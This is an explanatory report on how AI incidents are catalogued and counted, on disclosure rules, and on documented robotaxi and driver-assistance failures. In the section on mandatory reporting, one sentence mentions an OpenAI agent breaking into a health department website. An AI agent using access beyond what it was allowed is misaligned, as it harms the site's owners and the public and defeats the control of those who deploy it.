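Catalogue records seldom show whether a failure involved brittleness, but researchers can still count the records, and the counts are rising fast. The totals alone can't show that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because they also depend on how much people use the systems and on who reports what.

### The totals

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. The monthly count in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326.

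The AI Incident Database (AIID) has grown faster since then. It numbers its incidents in order, and by mid-November 2026 its front page showed incident 1828. The ranges below come mostly from Atherton's quarterly *AI Incident Roundup* (2025, 2026).

| Period | Incident numbers | New records |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
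| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 |

The last period is two weeks longer than the others. Allowing for that, the database was adding records almost 80% faster than a year earlier.

Different people get different totals from the same catalogue. Stanford HAI warns that the figures for past years keep changing as editors add older events. According to TechRound (2026), the news site Cybernews counted 346 AIID incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI. For AIM, counting rules affect the total much more. The OECD counted about 18,900 incidents and hazards in AIM in mid-November 2026. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) kept only events since 2016 in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, merged duplicates, and removed events already in the AIID or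 AIAAIC. That left 6,129 AIM incidents up to early September.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The number of recorded incidents $N$ is the product of three factors:

$$N = E \times h \times r.$$

$E$ is exposure, the amount of use, such as miles driven or applicants screened. $h$ is the number of harms per use, and $r$ is the share of those harms recorded in the catalogue. Only $h$ measures how dangerous a system is to use. In the invented example below, a chatbot becomes half as dangerous per conversation, but its recorded incidents double because people use it four times as much. If more interest from journalists also doubles the share of harms recorded, the count quadruples instead of doubling.

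| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2, with more reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 400 million | 400 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of harms recorded | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | 400 |

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate these factors for real systems. The AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, is on the team. Their main case concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

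| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
| Individual cases behind the AIM entries | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

AIM's count grew tenfold in a year, but most of its 77 entries for 2025 were duplicates or general stories about chatbots. The estimates suggest that the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, while the chance that any one conversation was harmful fell by almost half.

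The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of harmful answers from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which used difficult conversations, so the true share may be lower in both years. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When they allowed for errors in their figures, they found a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% chance that the rate of harm had risen. In the remaining cases, the trends were too uncertain to classify. In a similar calculation for automated vehicles, reported crashes nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025 while the estimated rate per mile fell.

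Companies seldom publish how much people use their AI systems, so most systems lack even rough figures for exposure. The OECD instead divides AIM's incidents by all the AI-related events in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation from January, reported that this rate was stable, and the OECD now reports that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. Dividing by news events corrects for growing attention to AI, but news coverage is a poor measure of how much people use it. For example, a month of stories about AI companies' share prices would lower the rate even if no system became safer.

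Counts would still be useful for comparing years if $r$ stayed the same, because it would cancel out. Dividing the growth in incidents by the growth in use would then give the change in danger. Mengesha and colleagues therefore trust trends more than totals, provided that the collection method is fixed, but the AIID's method is not fixed.

### When editors go looking

At least 15 of the 148 new records in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. They include 14 of the 25 records in the roundup's group on political influence. According to the roundup, reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to read the local coverage more closely, then to search for earlier incidents that foreign media had ignored.

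Atherton warns against reading such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurs in a country. The search made the record more complete by adding real incidents that the database would otherwise have lacked. But it also raised $r$ for one country and one kind of harm, so a chart of political deepfakes by quarter would show a surge due in large part to one editor's search.

The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021 and an earthquake warning system's failure in February 2023. The preceding roundup, from the AI Incident Database (2026), lists four records for altered videos of Croatian public figures, one from 2023 and three from 2024. Late additions like these keep raising the totals for past years. Because of them, the number of records added in a quarter does not measure how many incidents occurred in it.

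Changes in media coverage can raise or lower the incident count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that public interest in AI tends to grow with its use, so reports increase even if the danger doesn't. But as AI becomes routine, each failure is less newsworthy and more of them go unreported. The paper suggests that the second effect is much larger, but only as a suspicion.

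### Six stages between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public catalogue as a six-stage funnel. Two of their examples show that an incident's chance of getting through depends on the kind of harm. In the first, an automated vehicle is involved in a fatal crash and a regulator investigates. In the second, a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes.

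1. Detection: the harm has to be noticeable. Everyone notices a fatal crash, but a rejected borrower sees one rejection and not the pattern.
2. Attribution: somebody has to recognize it as a failure of AI. The borrower may not know that software made the decision.
3. Recording: somebody has to make a record, and it has to survive. Police document the crash, while the lender may delete its old scores when it replaces the model.
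4. Disclosure and reporting: the record has to reach someone who will report it. The lender has no reason to publish its scores, and no single borrower can afford to sue for them.
5. Capture: the catalogue has to pick up the report. Its editors or software may miss a story in a small local newspaper.
6. Scope: the report has to fit the catalogue's definition. The AIID would treat a purely statistical study of the lender's scores as an issue, not an incident.

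The percentages below are invented because Mengesha and colleagues do not give numbers for the stages. Each percentage is the chance of passing a stage after passing all the earlier ones.

| Stage | Fatal crash | Unfair credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 10% |
| Attribution | 95% | 10% |
| Recording | 100% | 50% |
| Disclosure and reporting | 95% | 5% |
| Capture | 95% | 20% |
| Scope | 100% | 50% |
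| All six | 86% | 0.0025% |

The chance of reaching the catalogue is the product of the six. For the credit score it is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.000025,$$

or one in 40,000. No single stage is that severe. If seven people died in separate crashes and the lender wrongly turned away 40,000 borrowers, the catalogue would hold about six records of the crashes and one of the loans.

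The funnel can also create false trends. Suppose a new law makes lenders tell applicants when software has scored them, and the share of unfair scores attributed to software rises from 10% to 50%. Records of unfair scores would then increase fivefold even if the scoring had not changed.

Some harms rarely appear in incident counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AIID, AIM and AIAAIC incidents involving children. It notes that slow harms, such as a growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone can report. None of the records contains a child's own account. Incident counts can also make open companies look more dangerous. Kumar and colleagues caution that, in their registry of agent failures, companies with well-developed disclosure programs become more visible, while working safeguards are seldom mentioned. The registry's largest source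 is a single independent research site.

In a mature reporting system, researchers can estimate how many incidents go unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, which found that about 91% reached the aviation authority's reporting systems. Analysts can use a figure like that to correct the total, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents in general.

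A catalogue can provide a minimum, since at least as much harm has occurred as it correctly records. Mengesha and colleagues think this holds for most kinds of harm even if a catalogue counts some events twice, because it misses so many others. That seems right for the total, but the 77 AIM entries that were reduced to three cases show that a minimum is dependable only after someone has checked the entries.

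### The falling share of robustness failures

In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the category that looks most like brittleness is lack of capability or robustness. Although incident totals have risen, MIT reports that this category's share of reported incidents fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year. In MIT's overview of the data, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025.

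A falling share of robustness failures is weak evidence that systems have become more robust, though this is plausible because large recent models do cope better with many changes that defeated older ones. If a catalogue has 50 robustness failures among 100 incidents in one year and 60 among 300 in a later year, their share drops from 50% to 20% even though their number has grown. Allmendinger and colleagues' data suggest that something like this has happened. Among incidents they could link to a listed company's filings, they found 92 system failures from 2016 to 2019 and 378 from 2024 to September 2026, a rise from about 23 a year to about 140. Their category is broader than MIT's, since it includes security flaws and false information, and neither figure accounts for the growth in AI use.

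A second reading is that misuse has increased, which is almost certainly true. MIT finds that systems for generating images, video and voices now account for around half of reported incidents, up sharply since 2022. Convincing fakes have become much cheaper and easier to make in that time, and they are clearly useful to criminals. A separate count by Cybernews similarly found deepfakes in 179 of 346 incidents for 2025.

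Coverage has changed as well. A scam that uses a celebrity's face is an easy story for the media to report, and the AIID may give each impersonated celebrity a separate record. The searches in Kosovo and Croatia added more records of fakes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and finds that some make up a growing share of coverage, while others have declined or risen and then fallen. It measures media coverage, which may not necessarily match changes in the incidents themselves.

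Some failures may also have moved to another category. MIT reports that the share of incidents involving false or misleading information has risen since 2022. When a chatbot invents a court decision, the incident can fall into that category, although the model's lack of capability may be the cause. Such failures were rare in 2021 because few people were using chatbots for legal research.

Increased misuse probably explains a good part of the change, with coverage and categories also contributing. The data do not show whether robustness failures have become rarer per use. MIT's category also combines a lack of capability with a lack of robustness, so it includes systems that were never good enough for their task. MIT describes such trends as indicative and recommends checking them with further analysis.

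### What companies disclose

A company usually knows more about its system's failure than any journalist, so its own reports could fill gaps in the record. Allmendinger and colleagues examined one possible source, companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Registered companies must tell investors about important risks and can face legal liability for misleading statements. The team collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in AI incidents, then sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination or security flaws.

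For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In half of these, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, but in 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In one case where filings did not cover the risk, changes to Google's search engine cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, fewer than 2%.

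A company that lists many risks could match some incidents by luck. To check this, the team randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in a given year. In the shuffled data, companies would have disclosed 29% of the harms to society in advance, but they had actually disclosed 1%, so chance does not explain the gap. The gap does not show that companies broke the law, which requires them to disclose what matters to investors. Damage to public debate may cost a company nothing, while a failed product can lead to lawsuits and recalls.

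Company filings did not mention the relevant type of risk for 61% of system failures from 2016 to 2019, compared with 19% of those since 2024. But a filing counts as a match if it mentions the right type of risk at all, and many of the matching passages are general warnings that a company's AI may make mistakes. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to add details about the particular technology, product or harm. Investigators will rarely learn from a filing whether a system failed because conditions had changed. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

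### Mandatory reporting

The usual proposal for a better record is to require companies by law to report incidents. Three existing rules show how much that can achieve: an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator; Article 73 of the EU AI Act; and California's SB 53, which covers "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The deadlines for the two AI laws come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

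| | US crash order | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Named makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models |
| What | Crashes with certain consequences | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| How soon | Within days for the most serious crashes | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
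| Status | In operation since 2021 | Rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 | Already in effect in 2026 |
| Are the reports public? | Yes | No | No |

The crash order has produced the best data. For automated driving systems, its 2023 version covers crashes where the system was on within 30 seconds of impact and there were consequences such as a death, a hospital stay, an inflated airbag or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA recorded 1,021 such crashes for 2025, but warns that first reports may be incomplete and that several companies may report the same crash. The order does not cover failures without a crash, which may reveal as much about brittleness as a collision does. The AIID has recorded, for example, a Waymo car that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped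 near oncoming traffic. Mengesha and colleagues also had no official count of miles driven to divide by, so they had to estimate it from an industry association's totals and Waymo's announcements.

Article 73 probably has no practical effect yet, and it will not cover near misses. Providers will report to national authorities, which, according to Mengesha and colleagues, have no duty to combine or publish the reports. The EU could therefore end up with a much better record than the AIID's, but one whose incidents outside researchers can't count. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

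California's SB 53 requires only a handful of developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Its definition of these incidents is so narrow that it may not have covered even the break-in at Hugging Face. It doesn't cover ordinary scams, biased hiring tools or crashes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version of the New York bill would have tied incidents to critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

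Mengesha and colleagues write that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reporting as of May 2026. But China has required companies offering generative AI to report illegal content to the government since August 2023, as Wei and Heim describe. Australia may also start requiring reports. After an OpenAI agent broke into a health department website in June 2026, the prime minister announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reports, according to an AIM entry from November.

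Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, even when the law requires reporting. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents. Companies may also avoid looking for incidents if reporting one can lead to a fine. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that few systems work well for both learning and punishment. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may also need several channels, because developers, deployers and victims each know different parts of what happened.

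New reporting laws will also distort trends in incident counts. If the share of harms on record rises from 10% to 80% when a law takes effect, the count will rise eightfold even if the number of harms stays the same. To tell whether systems have become more dangerous, analysts will have to compare years under the same reporting rules and account for how much people used the systems.

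## Recorded failures of automated vehicles

Failures of automated vehicles are among the best documented AI failures, because federal investigators can obtain a vehicle's logs and companies must explain safety recalls in writing. In a few cases, these records show what the vehicle detected, what it predicted would happen and why it acted as it did.

An automated vehicle repeats three steps many times a second. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path and speed that keep the vehicle clear of those places. Each step mostly relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can lead to a bad plan even when the planning step works correctly. In one case that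 Atherton lists, a delivery robot reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter because it had not detected the glass.

Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and stays responsible. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within set areas or conditions and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. The vehicle can request advice from a person in a distant office, which the industry calls remote assistance.

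### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system and an employee behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

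| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
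| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the system discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. Calculating speed takes at least two positions, and each new label left the system with only one, so it treated her as standing still. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, not across it.

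Uber's design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

The car had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 135 feet to stop. By the time the system recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 75 feet away.

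The system then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

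The operator was looking down toward a cell phone from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. She had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

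The Volvo's own emergency braking, another safeguard, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars could interfere and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

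This failure showed brittleness in a common situation. Uber allowed testing at night and at up to 45 mph, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. People cross roads between crosswalks every day, but the designers had not accounted for this and relied on a human operator to handle it.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also made Volvo's braking available during automated driving. In a replay of the recorded sensor data, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is encouraging, but replaying the crash that prompted the repair is like testing a model on its training data. Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora less than three years after the crash, so nobody found out how well the repair would have worked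 in a large commercial service.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its taxi had driven on with a pedestrian underneath. After a collision, the software either kept the taxi in place or moved it out of the lane. Moving makes sense after another car has scraped the taxi's side, since a stopped vehicle in traffic can cause a second crash. Exponent found that the software had misjudged the pedestrian's position at impact and therefore classified a frontal collision as a side impact. Her legs were visible to one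 of the taxi's side cameras, but the system did not recognize that a person was under the car. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about five million miles without anyone at the wheel. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance is between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without having one.

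The repair never had a real trial because California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company then stopped driverless service nationwide. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. A researcher who relied on those reports would have recorded an ordinary collision started by a human driver.

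### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's cases are harder to interpret, because two parties are supposed to be watching the road. NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. It sorted 467 of them into three groups:

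- In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid.
- In 145, the car left the road where traction was poor, for example on wet pavement.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

NHTSA had detailed data on 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in more than half of them. The agency also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part. Its explanation was that Autopilot made drivers overconfident in the system and did too little to keep them attentive.

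In most of these frontal crashes, neither the car nor the driver responded to an obstacle ahead. NHTSA concentrated on the drivers' failure to respond. Its findings are strong evidence that Tesla's supervision of drivers was inadequate, but they do not explain why the software missed so many stationary vehicles.

Tesla's remedy, a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, had the same focus. It added more prominent warnings and more checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Within five months NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall was enough, because updated Teslas had continued to crash. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

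Later investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that handles city streets but still requires an attentive driver. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. These crashes are much closer to the covariate shift described earlier, because the scene is the same but the camera's image is degraded. A year later the agency opened another investigation, into reports that cars using the system had run red lights or entered the wrong lane, though opening an investigation does not mean the agency has found a defect.

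It is sometimes unclear whether the system was even on. Atherton lists a fatal crash into a Texas home after which the driver reportedly said that a driver-assistance mode had been engaged. A driver has an obvious reason to blame the system, and only the car's data can show whether it was on.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for these buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in itself, describes the cause unusually clearly.

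Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no known problems with stopped buses until a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a stopped bus as if it were blocking the bus, and the car drove past.

The distribution shift happened inside the car's software, while school buses and streets stayed the same. One part of the software had started to give another part different predictions, and a rule that had worked well with the old predictions worked badly with the new ones.

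Through its monitoring, Waymo later traced the first known case of a car passing a stopped school bus to September 22. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on October 17. Waymo sent a correction to all affected cars between November 5 and 17, and formally recalled 3,067 driving systems in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its repairs sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

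But the violations continued. At 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the agent answered no. The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

This incident resembles the earlier fault but has a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car stopped correctly and sent an appropriate query to the person responsible for resolving its uncertainty, but that person gave the wrong answer, so the handover made things worse. Five human drivers also passed the same bus at the same stop, which makes the incident a poor example of a machine failing where people succeed.

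The NTSB is investigating other incidents in Austin, including one on March 25 that Audacy describes in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. Koopman, an independent critic of the industry's safety practices, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully addressed the problem.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is good evidence that the correction did not end the violations, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because the original fault was widespread for only about two months and the period afterward was much longer. If there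 had been 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the next six months of school, most would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate had halved. The comparison also depends on how many cars were on the road in each period. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but violations can go unnoticed or uncited.

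### Closed freeways

The 13 construction-zone events that the AI Incident Database combines in one record took place on three days. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into planned freeway works on April 11, 2026, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place to help the cars identify closures and respond to them better.

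On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These explanations call for different repairs. The first is a perception problem, while the second is a planning problem that better cameras would not solve, because a car can recognize the cones and still enter the lane behind them to avoid another hazard.

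The first remedy did not prevent a related failure in another region a month later. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 driving systems. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway trips on June 25.

It is unclear whether this second remedy has held. California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 17 after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The article does not connect the ban to construction zones, and the incidents may have had other causes.

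### Flooded roads

The robotaxi that entered floodwater in San Antonio on April 20 had detected the water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads the car might slow down, but not stop, for water it could not safely cross. The road in San Antonio had a 40 mph limit. Stopping on a fast road is dangerous, which may be why the software did not always stop the car, though Waymo's filing does not give a reason.

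The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out the goal that a system should detect unfamiliar conditions and act cautiously. This car detected them and slowed down, but that was not cautious enough for water that could carry the car away.

Waymo had no software fix ready, but the same day it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. The weather controls work only if someone predicts the flood. On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road. AJC (2026) reports that a videographer for the city's newspaper spent two and a half hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes because her Waymo got stuck three times. Waymo blamed the "unpredicted and rapid nature" of the storm.

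The interim remedy failed within a month. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company then stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already stopped it in San Antonio.

A Waymo had the opposite problem during a storm in San Francisco that November. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how the car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes that cars could still use. Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area that day, as *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) reports. A stopped car is much better than one in a creek, but the two cases show how little room there is between too bold and too timid. The car needs a good estimate of the water's depth, which human drivers often lack too. Driving into floodwater accounts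 for more than half of flood drownings in the United States.

### Whether robotaxis crash less often than people

Judging how safe the vehicles are overall requires comparing their crash rate per mile with that of human drivers on similar roads, which can't be done from these cases alone.

Waymo's own researchers published the most detailed comparison in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, through January of that year. For human drivers, the researchers used police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for the kinds of streets Waymo's cars drove on and for unreported minor crashes. They counted crashes regardless of fault.

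| Crashes | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With a suspected serious injury or death | 85% fewer | 39% to 99% fewer |
| At intersections with another vehicle, with any injury | 96% fewer | 87% to 99% fewer |

In the same study, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The interval for serious injuries is wide because such crashes are rare. At the human rate of about 0.23 per million miles, human drivers would have about 13 in 56.7 million miles, and Waymo had two. If crashes occur at random, a count of two is compatible with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 over that distance. Compared with the expected 13, that range is a reduction of 45% to 98%, close to the published interval. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles through September 2025, again show a reduction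 of about 90% in serious crashes, based on more events.

Insurance claims offer a partial check, since a claim involves a judgment about liability. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison covering 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have generated about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance, while Waymo had nine and two. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims when compared with newer cars, many of which have automatic emergency braking, so the result does not depend on including older cars.

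These differences are too large to dismiss as luck, and I would not expect better adjustments to reverse them.

 Still, independent researchers have raised several objections to the comparisons:

- Waymo employees wrote or helped write both studies, and the mileage comes from the company.
- The human average includes drunk, sleepy and reckless drivers. A careful, sober driver has fewer crashes than the average, so the advantage over that driver is smaller.
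- The 56.7 million miles were almost all on ordinary streets, and say little about freeways.
- The miles combine many software versions, so the average may not describe the current one.

Weather also complicates safety comparisons between Waymo and human drivers. When Waymo suspends service in a storm, its cars avoid some of the most dangerous miles, while many people still have to drive home. Staying off flooded roads makes Waymo's passengers safer, but it also makes the software look better in the comparison, even though the benefit comes from the decision to suspend service.

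The figures also provide almost no evidence about deaths. At the 2013 national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would prove little. The results apply only to Waymo, because Tesla's driver-assistance crashes involve a human supervisor and Cruise's software was different.

### Safer on average, worse in places

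A vehicle can have far fewer crashes than people do and still fail in situations that most people would handle. People crash mostly because they are distracted, drunk, tired or in a hurry, and a robotaxi is none of these. Its own weaknesses lie elsewhere. In this invented example, the figures are injury crashes per 100 million miles:

| Cause | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention, alcohol, speeding and misjudgment | 390 | 50 |
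| Odd situations | 10 | 30 |
| All | 400 | 80 |

The robotaxis have 80% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but three times as many in unusual situations. Replacing the human drivers would prevent 320 injury crashes, but some of the remaining 80 would look inexcusable, like the one in which a taxi drove off with a person underneath it. A regulator can use the overall figure to decide whether to allow the cars at all, and the figure for unusual situations to decide what the company has to repair.

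It is sometimes unclear how to classify a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that estimate is right, the software did better than a person would have, but the estimate depends on a model that Waymo chose.

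Robotaxis that run the same software can also make the same mistakes. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, we learn little about the next driver, but seven Waymos drove into Bay Area construction lanes on a single day because they all ran the same software. The August 2025 release likewise put the school-bus fault in some 3,000 driving systems. Shared software also makes repairs faster, and Waymo installed its correction in every affected car in only 12 days. But a rare fault can cause many failures at once when conditions suddenly trigger it, and an average over past miles may not reflect it.

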